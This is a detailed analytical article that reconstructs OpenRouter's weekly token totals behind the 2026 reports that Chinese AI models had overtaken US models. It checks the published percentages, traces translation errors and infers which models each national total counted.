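# The weekly OpenRouter token figures behind the February 2026 report that Chinese AI models had overtaken US models

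## What OpenRouter counts and what was reported in February 2026

OpenRouter is a US service that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models from many companies through one programming interface. It publishes rankings of those models by how much text each one processes. In late February 2026, Chinese media reported, based on those rankings, that Chinese AI models had processed more text in a week than US models for the first time. National Business Daily (NBD), a Chinese newspaper, had added up the figures in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Its totals were 4.12 trillion tokens for Chinese models against 2.94 trillion for US models in the week of 9–15 February, and 5.16 trillion against 2.7 trillion in the week of 16–22 February.

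News outlets have regularly published similar totals since. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for US models in the week ended 22 November 2026. In these comparisons, a model counts as Chinese or US based on the nationality of the company that developed it, regardless of where it runs or who uses it.

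### From a request to the count

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A common English word is often one token, while a long or rare word may be several. Tokenizers differ between companies, so the same sentence can take more tokens in one model than in another.

OpenRouter's count starts with an application, such as a coding assistant, sending OpenRouter a request over the internet with an access key. The sample request in OpenRouter's developer guide, *Quickstart*, names OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model and contains one message, a question about the meaning of life. The application can also include its web address and title so that OpenRouter can credit it in a separate ranking of apps.

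OpenRouter then acts as a proxy, as the programmer Willison (2025) described it in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*. It passes the request to a provider, a company that runs the model on its servers, and returns the answer to the application. The provider doesn't have to be the company that developed the model. If a request fails, OpenRouter can automatically switch to a fallback.

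In this exchange, the prompt tokens are the text that went into the model, and the completion tokens are the text that came out. OpenRouter takes both counts from the provider's own tokenizer, according to *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, the documentation for its downloadable data. It adds them together and credits the sum to the model.

When a user asks an agent a question, OpenRouter can count the text of that question several times. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps and calls on other software. In an example from OpenRouter, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model replies with an instruction to run a weather tool, the program runs it and sends the result back, and the model writes its answer. If the first prompt is 100 tokens long and the instruction is 20, the second prompt is 150, because it repeats both and adds a 30-token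 weather report. If the final answer is 50 tokens long, OpenRouter's count rises by 320 tokens, although the user reads only the 50 in the answer.

Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported in *State of AI*, a summary of a study of OpenRouter's data, that OpenRouter had more than 5 million developers, over 300 models and more than 60 providers, and handled over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025. That agrees with the 7.18 trillion tokens that Yicai Global gives for the week ended 24 November. Only one of that week's top nine models, MiniMax M2, was Chinese, which is why a Chinese lead less than three months later made news.

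### The counting rule

OpenRouter describes its method in the September 2026 version of its rankings page, *AI Model Rankings*. It ranks models by prompt plus completion tokens, totaled for each day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Each model variant has a separate total, and the totals exclude requests that a user or an app keeps private.

Beijing is eight hours ahead of UTC, so a Monday-to-Sunday week in UTC ends at 8 a.m. the following Monday in China. A total taken before then is missing part of Sunday, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce a published number.

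A variant is a version of a model that OpenRouter lists and ranks separately, such as a free one. Song Xinyue of NBD reported that the free version of Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese model, ranked second in the week of 9–15 March 2026 with 1.34 trillion tokens (宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜*). Any use of the paid version was counted separately. A model whose traffic is split this way can rank lower than its combined use would place it, or drop off the chart.

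OpenRouter's weekly chart excludes private requests, so even the platform total, the sum of everything in the chart, is less than all the traffic OpenRouter carries. The rankings page gives no figure for the difference.

Most of the rule also covers February, although the page's wording dates from seven months after the report. The downloadable data go back to 1 January 2025, and OpenRouter documents the same method for them, adding prompt and completion tokens, using UTC days and treating variants separately. The documentation does not mention private requests, so that part of the rule is less certain for February.

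### Three displays of the same traffic

OpenRouter presents its usage data in several ways, and news reports have mixed them up. Its Top Models chart shows weekly usage, naming the most-used models and grouping all remaining traffic as Others. OpenRouter says the chart names the top ten models, while Yicai Global says the top nine. NBD's national totals come from the models named in this chart.

The leaderboard is a ranked table of models. Its "This Week" setting covers the last seven complete UTC days, so a reader who opens it on a Thursday sees the previous Thursday through Wednesday. This period matches NBD's Monday-to-Sunday calendar week only on a Monday, once Sunday's total is complete.

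OpenRouter's Market Share chart groups models by developer, which it calls the model author, and labels the measure as a share of text requests. Grouping models this way can change who appears to lead. On the leaderboard for the week to 15 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first with 17.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had three models in the top ten, with 11.5, 8.02 and 4.32 trillion tokens, for a total of 23.84 trillion, more than GPT-5.6 Luna. No display on the page groups models by country, so NBD had to do that itself.

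The downloadable data allow a finer check than any of the three, because they list the top 50 models for each day and combine the rest in a row called "other". That row includes much less than the Others block in the weekly chart. For example, a model in twentieth place has its own row in the data but is counted under Others in the chart.

### NBD's report

The two weeks in NBD's report look like this, in trillions of tokens:

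| Calendar week | Chinese models | US models | Chinese total as a multiple of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February 2026 | 4.12 | 2.94 | 1.40 |
| 16–22 February 2026 | 5.16 | 2.70 | 1.91 |

The URL of the report on NBD's website is dated 1 March 2026. According to its headline, usage of Chinese models had passed that of US models for the first time, and four Chinese models dominated the global top five. Other outlets were citing the figures on 28 February, so the website copy cannot be their first appearance.

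The developers behind the models that recur in the coverage are these:

- MiniMax, of Shanghai, developed M2.5, the most-used model on OpenRouter at the time.
- Moonshot AI, of Beijing, developed Kimi K2.5.
- Zhipu AI, of Beijing, which also goes by Z.ai, developed GLM-5.
- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, developed V3.2.
- StepFun, of Shanghai, developed Step 3.5 Flash, which reached the top three in March.
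- Google developed Gemini 3 Flash Preview.
- Anthropic, of San Francisco, developed Claude Opus 4.6.

Two details in NBD's Chinese text are easy to lose in English. One is its term for what it measures, 调用量, which literally means "call volume" and which Yicai Global translates that way. A call is a request, but the figures are in tokens, and OpenRouter warns that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending. The other is the qualifier 上榜, "on the list", which the March report applies to its national totals. It excludes Chinese and US models with too little traffic to be named in the chart, so each total covers only a country's charted models, and the country's whole traffic on OpenRouter is larger by an unknown amount.

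### How the figures spread

The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily published the figures for both weeks on 28 February. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What's the Reason?* took them from Sing Tao Daily and gave South Korean readers the dates and all four totals. It also reports that Chinese models "have been used more frequently" than American ones. Token totals cannot show how often models were used, since a few long requests can use more tokens than many short ones.

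CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, ran the story on the same day. Its article, *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), is time-stamped 17:31 Beijing time. It opens with that week's rankings: about 1.7 trillion tokens for M2.5, 997 billion for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 798 billion for DeepSeek V3.2, and more than 600 billion each for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Further down, CGTN cites NBD's totals of 5.16 and 2.7 trillion and dates them only to earlier in February.

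The four Chinese models in CGTN's list total roughly 3.7 trillion tokens, well short of NBD's 5.16 trillion, so one set of figures can't be used to check the other. They most likely differ because they cover different periods. A leaderboard read on the afternoon of 28 February would cover 21–27 February, and five of those seven days fall after the end of NBD's second week. The order of the models also suggests different periods. CGTN puts DeepSeek V3.2 ahead of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, whereas The Asia Business Daily, writing about NBD's weeks, puts it behind them.

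CGTN's headline also described usage on OpenRouter as "global token usage". The China Daily reporter Cheng (2026) did the same in April in *Chinese AI models lead global token consumption*, which reported a fifth straight week in which Chinese models had outpaced US ones in global usage. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, named OpenRouter in the text but not in the headline. Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) credited OpenRouter in its opening paragraph, then treated the numbers as evidence of a shift in the "global AI landscape".

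NBD's own headline had already referred to a global top five, so the word did not originate with foreign-language editors. Coverage of a later week shows how OpenRouter's total came to be described as worldwide usage. On 12 October 宋 (2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, reported a calculation from OpenRouter's data that put the total usage of AI models globally at 172 trillion tokens for 5–11 October. That figure is OpenRouter's platform total. The same afternoon Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, wrote in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that "AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens".

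NBD reported 86.74 trillion tokens for the Chinese models on the list and 18.97 trillion for the US ones. Chu gave the same numbers but also left out the restriction to listed models. NBD assigned the other 66.29 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens, or 39 per cent, to neither country.

### The questions for a checker

The February figures therefore rest on a newspaper's addition of part of one platform's traffic. To decide what they are worth, a checker has to answer these questions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

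1. Do the weekly totals agree with one another, and with the percentage changes that news outlets printed beside them?
2. Which models did NBD add up for each country, and can someone else arrive at the same sums?
3. How much traffic lay in the Others block, and could it have reversed the Chinese lead?
4. Which models and applications caused the totals to move as they did?
5. How much work, and how much money, did the tokens on each side represent?
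6. How closely do OpenRouter's users resemble the wider market for AI models?
7. What claim do the figures support, and in what words can a writer quote them accurately?

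## Assembling the weekly figures and checking the percentages

From 9 February to 6 December 2026, Chinese models had the larger weekly total on OpenRouter in 40 of 43 calendar weeks. US models led in the week of 23 February–1 March, right after the two weeks in NBD's report, and in the two weeks from 13 to 26 April. News outlets that reported a 30th straight week of Chinese leadership in November were counting from 27 April, not February.

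The series has to come from separate weekly reports, most of which give each country's total for a calendar week and its percentage change from the week before. Dividing a week's total by one plus the change gives the previous week's total, so 4.4 trillion tokens after a rise of 10 per cent means 4 trillion the week before. We can use this result to check the total reported for the earlier week, or to fill it in where no report gives it.

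### From 2 February to 22 March

NBD's reports cover most of these seven weeks. For 9–15 March, 宋 gave 4.69 trillion tokens for Chinese models, up 11.83 per cent, and 3.294 trillion for US models, down 9.33 per cent. For the following week, Lv (2026) reported 7.359 trillion Chinese and 3.536 trillion US tokens in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, written for the business news group Yicai. *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026), an article in the newsletter AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide, gives the same Chinese total for that week but 2.954 trillion for the US. It also gives a platform total of 20.4 trillion, up 20.7 per cent, which implies 16.9 trillion the week before.

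In trillions of tokens, with italics for totals worked out from a later percentage, the series is:

| Calendar week | Chinese total | US total | Platform total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 February | 2.27 | more than 2.27 | – | NBD |
| 9–15 February | 4.12 | 2.94 | – | NBD |
| 16–22 February | 5.16 | 2.70 | – | NBD |
| 23 February–1 March | *3.11* | *3.97* | – | changes reported for 2–8 March |
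| 2–8 March | 4.19 | *3.63* | – | NBD; US total from 宋 |
| 9–15 March | 4.69 | 3.294 | *16.9* | 宋; platform total from AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |
| 16–22 March | 7.359 | 3.536 or 2.954 | 20.4 | Lv; AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |

The US entry for 2–8 February is only a lower limit. NBD reported that Chinese models first took the lead the following week, so the US total must have been above the Chinese total of 2.27 trillion tokens.

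*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) provides an outside check on the 5.16 trillion. It counted 5.3 trillion tokens for Chinese models out of 8.7 trillion in the top ten. The article appeared on 25 February, so it covers roughly the same week, and its Chinese figure is within 3 per cent of NBD's. The remaining 3.4 trillion is well above NBD's US total of 2.7 trillion. Gülen may have used a longer list of models or a different seven days, and some of the remainder may not be American.

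Recomputing the changes from one week to the next gives these percentages. Italics mark published changes that served to fill gaps in the series, so they can't also test it:

| Calendar week | Chinese change | US change |
|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | +81.5 | unknown |
| 16–22 February | +25.2 | −8.2 |
| 23 February–1 March | −39.7 | +47.0 |
| 2–8 March | *+34.9* | *−8.5* |
| 9–15 March | +11.9 | *−9.33* |
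| 16–22 March | +56.9 | +7.35 or −10.32 |

The published percentages match the weekly totals except for the week of 9–15 March, when tokens rose from 4.19 trillion to 4.69 trillion. That is a rise of 11.93 per cent, but 宋 printed 11.83. Rounding explains the difference if the earlier total was 4.194 trillion before NBD shortened it to 4.19, because the rise is then 11.83 per cent.

The Chinese total changed by a quarter or more in five of these six weekly steps. In the week of 9–15 February it was 1.4 times the US total, a lead that a typical weekly change could erase.

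### The rise of 127 per cent

Coverage of the February figures also included a 127 per cent rise in three weeks for Chinese models. Dividing 5.16 by 2.27 gives 2.27 (the repeated number is a coincidence), which is an increase of 127 per cent.

The three weeks are the calendar weeks of 2–8, 9–15 and 16–22 February, so there are two weekly increases, of 81.5 and 25.2 per cent. They compound to the same 2.27 (1.815 × 1.252), equivalent to steady growth of 51 per cent a week. A reader who takes "in three weeks" to mean three increases will look for the starting total in the wrong week, 26 January–1 February, and will underestimate the pace at 31 per cent a week.

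Most of the growth came in the first step, before NBD's second week began. The phrase also leaves out how quickly the rise ended. One week later the Chinese total had fallen to 3.11 trillion tokens, 37 per cent above its level of 2–8 February, and about 70 per cent of the gain had been lost.

### The US lead in late February

The figures for 23 February–1 March are calculated from the changes reported a week later. NBD's headline of 9 March, listed among the related articles under 宋's report of 16 March, gives 4.19 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 2–8 March, up 34.9 per cent. Dividing 4.19 by 1.349 gives 3.11 trillion for the week before.

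The US total for the week of 23 February–1 March can be calculated from later figures. US models had 3.294 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 March after a fall of 9.33 per cent, so they had 3.63 trillion in the week of 2–8 March. The reported change that week was a fall of 8.5 per cent, so they had 3.97 trillion in the week of 23 February–1 March. On these figures, US models were ahead of Chinese models in that earlier week by 0.86 trillion tokens, or 28 per cent.

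The result does not depend on the 8.5 per cent being exact. With a Chinese total of 3.11 trillion tokens, Chinese models could have kept their lead only if US traffic had *grown* by more than 17 per cent the following week.

NBD's wording supports the same conclusion. In its 9 March headline, NBD wrote that Chinese models had passed the US "again" (再次超过美国), which they could do only if they had fallen behind. On 16 March 宋 counted two consecutive weeks of Chinese leadership, whereas an unbroken lead since 9 February would have made five. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive later described a US lead in the week of 13–19 April as the first in nearly two months. That fits a US lead in the week of 23 February–1 March, seven weeks earlier. Otherwise, the last US lead would have been in the week of 2–8 February, ten weeks earlier.

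NBD's headline of 2 March, in the same list of related articles, is consistent with a sharp fall in the Chinese total. According to the headline, MiniMax M2.5 was still in first place but down 37 per cent, and GLM-5 had dropped off the chart, so GLM-5's remaining traffic no longer counted towards the Chinese total. Gülen had put M2.5 at 2.45 trillion tokens a week, which a 37 per cent fall would reduce to 1.54 trillion. CGTN's figure of about 1.7 trillion, which probably covers 21–27 February, lies between the two, as expected for seven days that began in the busier week.

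CGTN reported that Chinese models had overtaken US models on Saturday 28 February, the sixth day of a week in which US models were back in the lead. The totals it cited were correct for the week they covered, but they no longer reflected the current ranking.

### The 35 per cent rise in early March

The following week, the total for Chinese models rose 34.9 per cent to 4.19 trillion tokens, a partial recovery. The rise of 1.08 trillion made up a little over half of the previous week's fall of 2.05 trillion. The new total was 19 per cent below that of 16–22 February and barely above the 4.12 trillion at which they had first passed US models.

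Percentages taken from a low point make such a recovery look larger than it is. After a fall of 39.7 per cent, a total has to rise by 66 per cent to recover fully. Reporting February's 127 per cent rise and March's 35 per cent rise without the fall between them would wrongly suggest steady growth.

The ratio of Chinese to US tokens also fell, from 1.91 in the week of 16–22 February to 1.15 in the week of 2–8 March. In the week of 9–15 March, Chinese models processed 4.69 trillion tokens, still 9 per cent below their February peak. They passed that peak in the week of 16–22 March, with 7.359 trillion, 43 per cent above it.

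### Two US totals for 16–22 March

The sources disagree on whether the US total rose or fell this week. Lv gives 3.536 trillion tokens, up 7.3 per cent, and Science and Technology Daily repeated that total on 11 April. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide gives 2.954 trillion, down 10.32 per cent. Both percentages are correctly calculated from the previous week's 3.294 trillion, so the disagreement is over this week's total.

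The two tallies differ by 0.582 trillion tokens, which is about the weekly count for one model near the bottom of the chart. The seventh-place model had 0.666 trillion the week before. One tally probably leaves out a model that the other includes.

The next week's coverage used both tallies. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, gives US models 3.007 trillion tokens for 23–29 March, up 1.79 per cent. A paragraph later, it gives models "led by Anthropic and Google" 2.99 trillion and says that they declined. The rise is correct only if the previous week's total was 2.954 trillion, and the decline only if it was 3.536 trillion, which would make it a fall of 15 per cent.

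The choice of US figure does not affect who led, because the Chinese total was 2.1 times the higher figure and 2.5 times the lower one, but it does affect whether US usage appears to have risen or fallen. Each percentage has to be reported with the total it belongs to, and a series that continues to the late-March figure of 3.007 trillion tokens should use 2.954 trillion for the week before.

### Errors by a factor of ten

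Some English versions of these figures are ten times too large. At least one gives the 4.19万亿 (4.19 trillion) of early March as "41.9 trillion". GMT8 Press' *46.9 trillion Tokens!* (2026) has the wrong number in its headline and the right one, 4.69 trillion, in its text. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Why China’s AI Model Usage Surpassed the US* puts weekly usage at 9.8 × 10¹³ tokens. This is apparently the 9.857 trillion of 23–29 March, which should be written as 9.857 × 10¹².

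Chinese groups large numbers by four digits, where English groups them by three. 万 is ten thousand and 亿 is a hundred million, so 万亿 is one trillion and 4.19万亿 is 4.19 trillion. A translator who reads 亿 as a billion, the nearest English unit, gets a figure ten times too large. This mistake would produce all three of the wrong figures.

For March, the platform total was enough to reveal these errors. A country's charted models cannot process more tokens than the whole platform, and OpenRouter's total was 16.9 trillion in the week GMT8 Press' headline refers to. The newsletter article's 98 trillion tokens would have been more than four times the platform total for late March.

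The same test now works only if the checker knows which week the number is from. OpenRouter's platform total reached 46.7 trillion tokens in late June, and Chinese models alone had more than 60 trillion in September, so "46.9 trillion" now looks plausible for some week of 2026.

GMT8 Press also cites a JPMorgan Chase forecast that China's token consumption will grow "approximately 370 times", from about 1 trillion in 2025 to about 39 trillion in 2030. Those totals imply growth of about 39 times, so at least one of the three numbers is off by about a factor of ten.

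### The interruption in April

Chinese models widened their lead in late March and lost it within three weeks. In trillions of tokens, with calculated totals in italics:

| Calendar week | Chinese total | US total | Platform total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 March | 9.857 | 3.007 | 22.7 |
| 30 March–5 April | more than 6.24 | – | more than 22.7 |
| 6–12 April | *5.83* | *4.07* | more than 20.6 |
| 13–19 April | 4.441 | 4.908 | 20.6 |
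| 20–26 April | – | – | more than 20.6 |

The first row is Li's. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by the trade promotion body CCPIT, gives the lower limit for the next Chinese total. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus processed 4.6 and 1.64 trillion tokens in the week of 30 March–5 April, or 6.24 trillion together, and four more Chinese models ranked directly below or between them. A week later, all the charted Chinese models combined processed fewer tokens than those two had the week before.

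The figures for 13–19 April are from Coinlive, which reported that the Chinese total fell by 23.77 per cent from the previous week and the US total rose by 20.62 per cent. The previous week's totals were therefore 5.83 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 4.07 trillion for US models, making it the sixth week in a row since 2 March that Chinese models had led. In the week of 13 April the US total was 11 per cent larger than the Chinese total, which had fallen by 55 per cent since late March.

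The evidence that Chinese models did not lead in the week of 20–26 April is indirect. *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席* (宋, 2026) described the week of 1–7 June as the sixth straight week of Chinese leadership, which means the streak began in the week of 27 April–3 May. If Chinese models had also led the week before, the count would have been seven. No published total for 20–26 April confirms this inference, but readers can check it against OpenRouter's downloadable data, which cover that week.

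The platform total moved differently from the Chinese total. According to NBD's headline of 20 April, it fell for two weeks after ten weeks of growth (连涨十周后连降两周). Those ten weeks, which ended on 5 April, included the week of 23 February–1 March, so OpenRouter's total traffic kept rising while the Chinese total fell by two fifths. The platform total also recovered first in April. 宋 reported that it rose for seven consecutive weeks up to 7 June, starting with the week of 20–26 April, when Chinese models were still behind.

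### The unbroken lead since 27 April

Since June, the Chinese lead has been several times larger than it was in February. In the week of 1–7 June, Chinese models had 14.19 trillion tokens and US models had 3.2 trillion. For the week of 30 November–6 December, China National Radio's website, 央广网, reported totals of 135.43 trillion and 21.26 trillion in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). The Chinese total was 33 times what it had been in the week of 9–15 February, and the US total was seven times what it had been.

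The counts of consecutive weeks agree. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, counted 22–28 June as the ninth week, which puts the start of the run at 27 April. Every later count that NBD or Yicai has published for the weeks below fits that start date.

The percentage changes in this period need more care than the totals, because a model that enters the chart adds all its traffic to its country's total at once. 宋 (2026), in *前五全是中国产品！中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑*, reported that US usage rose 87.18 per cent in the week of 27 July–2 August, from 2.34 to 4.38 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna entered the chart that week with 1.95 trillion tokens, up 456 per cent, so it had already handled about 0.35 trillion the week before, when it was too small to appear. With that traffic included in the earlier total, the US rise would have been 63 per cent.

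New releases produce even larger percentages. *环比增长801%，DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量登顶全球第一* (宋, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 rose by 801 per cent to 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19–25 October. DeepSeek released the model on Saturday 17 October, so the previous week's 3.73 trillion tokens came from two days at most. Average daily use grew by about 157 per cent. Some of that growth came from a switch between versions, as the older V4.1 Flash fell by 45 per cent to 18 trillion tokens. Together, the two versions grew by about 42 per cent.

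Classifying one model differently can even turn a weekly fall into a rise. For 21–27 September, 宋 (2026) reported in *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑* that the Chinese total fell by 7.77 per cent, to 62.22 trillion tokens. An anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, ranked third that week with 13.9 trillion. Outsiders tested it and found that it split 50 sample texts into the same numbers of tokens as MiniMax's models do, but no company had confirmed that the model was theirs. The Chinese total cannot include it, because its tokens and those of the four Chinese models whose figures 宋 gives add up to 64.95 trillion, more than the reported total. If Space Bunny Alpha was a MiniMax model, Chinese usage in the chart rose by 13 per cent that week.

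Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave Chinese models 61.2 trillion tokens for 7–13 September and US models 21.8 trillion. The Chinese total was therefore only 2.8 times the US one, close to the 2.6 times that 宋's percentages imply for 25–31 May. NBD's figures imply only 14.2 trillion for US models a week later. A fall of 35 per cent in one week is possible on OpenRouter, but the two numbers come from different newsrooms, and the two US totals for March show that their tallies can differ.

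DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, a brief item from a Chinese technology site, supplies one of the November weeks. In trillions of tokens, selected weeks of the run are:

| Calendar week | Straight weeks | Chinese total | US total | Chinese total as a multiple of the US total | Platform total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 June | 6 | 14.19 | 3.20 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 宋 |
| 22–28 June | 9 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 4.8 | 46.7 | 宋 |
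| 27 July–2 August | 14 | 28.13 | 4.38 | 6.4 | 56.8 | 宋 |
| 7–13 September | 20 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 127 | Yicai Global |
| 21–27 September | 22 | 62.22 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 146 | 宋 |
| 5–11 October | 24 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | 172 | Chu |
| 19–25 October | 26 | 93.54 | 22.47 | 4.2 | 188 | 宋 |
| 2–8 November | 28 | 116.18 | 13.98 | 8.3 | 210 | DoNews |
| 16–22 November | 30 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 | 210 | Yicai Global |
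| 30 November–6 December | 32 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 6.4 | 235 | 央广网 |

The widest gap is between the last two rows. 央广网 reported that the Chinese total had dropped 18.4 per cent in the latest week, which puts it at 166 trillion for 23–29 November, about nine times the US total of 18.27 trillion. The platform total that week was 252 trillion.

Two platform totals for November need checking because they are almost identical. DoNews reports 210 trillion tokens for 2–8 November, up 8.25 per cent, and Yicai Global reports 210 trillion for 16–22 November, up 8.2 per cent. Each implies about 194 trillion for the week before. If both are right, OpenRouter's traffic went from 194 to 210 trillion, back to 194 and up to 210 again over four successive weeks. That could have happened, but an editor could also have reused an old figure. Adding up OpenRouter's daily data for 9–15 November would show whether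 traffic fell back to about 194 trillion that week.

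## Working out which models the national totals include

NBD's 5.16 trillion tokens for 16–22 February almost certainly came from only four Chinese models: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Its 2.7 trillion for the US was probably also the sum of four models. All other models counted towards neither country, so a total can rise or fall sharply when one model enters or leaves the chart, even if use of that model hardly changes.

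NBD limits its totals to models that are 上榜 ("on the list"). Yicai's reports are more exact. Lv counted "the top nine models" in March, and 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, did the same in November, with six Chinese models and three US ones. Where a report gives the tokens of the leading models, subtracting them from the national total shows how many other models that total can include.

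### The sums for early March

For 9–15 March, 宋 gave 1.75 trillion tokens for MiniMax M2.5, 1.34 trillion for the free version of Step 3.5 Flash and 1.04 trillion for DeepSeek V3.2. These add up to 4.13 trillion, which is 0.56 trillion less than the Chinese total of 4.69 trillion.

That remainder has to be a model in eighth or ninth place, because the seventh-placed model had 0.666 trillion. It can't be two models if the chart names nine and NBD counted the seventh, which was anonymous, for neither country. The US total was 3.294 trillion, and three models ranked below DeepSeek V3.2 could have had at most 3.12 trillion between them, so there were at least four US models. Four Chinese models, four US models and the anonymous model in seventh place fill all nine places:

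1.75 + 1.34 + 1.04 + 0.56 = 4.69

The percentage changes in the same report make it possible to do the same sum for the previous week, 2–8 March. M2.5 had since fallen by 6 per cent from about 1.86 trillion tokens, Step 3.5 Flash had risen by 79 per cent from about 0.75 trillion, and DeepSeek V3.2 had risen by 25 per cent from about 0.83 trillion. Subtracting these three from NBD's total of 4.19 trillion leaves 0.75 trillion. This most likely came from one more model, since two would have averaged less than 0.38 trillion each, too little for even tenth place in late February.

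### The four models behind 5.16 trillion

For 16–22 February, NBD reported that four Chinese models accounted for 85.7 per cent of the tokens used by the top five models. If those four make up the whole Chinese total of 5.16 trillion, the top five used 6.02 trillion and the one US model among them used 0.86 trillion. That is close to the 838 billion tokens listed for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in a copy of OpenRouter's leaderboard saved around 22 February. The same leaderboard has only four Chinese models in its top ten, so NBD probably had no fifth Chinese model to add.

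Gülen supplies three of the four numbers: 2.45 trillion tokens for M2.5, 1.21 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and 0.78 trillion for GLM-5. Subtracting them from 5.16 trillion leaves 0.72 trillion for DeepSeek V3.2, against 0.742 trillion on the leaderboard. In trillions of tokens, with calculated figures in italics, the two sets compare as follows:

| Model | Calendar week, 16–22 February | Leaderboard, about 22 February |
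|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| GLM-5 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | *0.72* | 0.742 |
| Chinese total | 5.16 | *5.62* |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | *0.86* | 0.838 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 0.644 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.549 |
| Trinity Large Preview (free) | – | 0.444 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 0.437 |
| US total | 2.70 | *3.54* |

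Placing Gülen's three counts in the calendar week is an inference. His percentage changes for these models (197, 20 and 158) match the leaderboard's, but his token counts don't, so the article seems to combine two displays. His Chinese total of 5.3 trillion would leave 0.86 trillion for DeepSeek V3.2, more than GLM-5 had, yet he ranks DeepSeek below GLM-5. NBD's total of 5.16 trillion is consistent with his ranking.

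For the same four Chinese models, the leaderboard total is 9 per cent higher than NBD's. The leaderboard covers the previous seven days, and M2.5's traffic was changing so fast that starting the week slightly earlier or later could change the total a lot. A gap of this size is therefore likely when checking NBD's total against a leaderboard.

### Where "61 per cent" comes from

Gülen's headline gave Chinese models a 61 per cent market share on OpenRouter. That figure is their share of the tokens used by the top ten models, 5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion. The leaderboard figures, 5.62 trillion out of 9.16 trillion, also give 61 per cent.

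The article describes the 61 per cent as a share of total token consumption, but it also puts the platform's weekly total at about 12.1 trillion tokens. The leading Chinese models' share of that total was 44 per cent. The headline figure is therefore accurate only as a share of the tokens used by the top ten models.

The Chinese share of February's traffic depends heavily on how many models the compiler includes and over what period. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* used the whole month and the top five. It gave M2.5 4.55 trillion tokens and Kimi K2.5 4.02 trillion, and put the Chinese share at nearly two-thirds. The alternatives are:

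| Models counted | Period | Chinese share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 16–22 February | 85.7 |
| Top five | February | nearly 67 |
| NBD's two national totals | 16–22 February | 65.6 |
| Top nine | leaderboard, about 22 February | 64.4 |
| Top ten | leaderboard, about 22 February | 61.4 |

Counting only the top five models gives the highest Chinese share for a single week because the next five on the leaderboard were all American. KrASIA's figure counts the same number of models but is much lower because it covers a month that includes 2–8 February, when US models still led.

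### A missing US model

The leaderboard also suggests that NBD left out a US model. Its first four US entries add up to 2.66 trillion tokens, close to NBD's 2.7 trillion. Trinity Large Preview (free), from the US company Arcee AI, ranked ninth with 0.444 trillion. A US total for the top nine models should have included it and come to about 3.1 trillion.

A difference in dates is a less likely explanation. If Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 0.86 trillion tokens in NBD's week, the remaining US models had 1.84 trillion. Without Trinity, the next three on the leaderboard had almost the same total, 1.82 trillion. With Trinity, the next four had 2.27 trillion, so their combined traffic would have to have been 19 per cent lower in NBD's week for dates to explain the difference.

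Trinity was free, but that probably doesn't explain the omission, because NBD counted a free version of Step 3.5 Flash in March and a free Nvidia model in July. The compiler may not have recognized Arcee as American, or the calendar week's chart may have differed from the leaderboard.

Adding Trinity would raise the US total for 16–22 February to about 3.14 trillion tokens and reduce the ratio of Chinese to US tokens from 1.91 to 1.64. Trinity's traffic the week before was within 3 per cent of the same level. If NBD omitted it that week too, the US total for 9–15 February would be about 3.4 trillion instead of 2.94 trillion, and the ratio about 1.2 instead of 1.4.

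### Anonymous models

Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter without revealing who made it, so anyone compiling national totals cannot assign it to a country. One such model, Hunter Alpha, launched on 11 March and ranked seventh for the week of 9–15 March, with 0.666 trillion tokens in five days.

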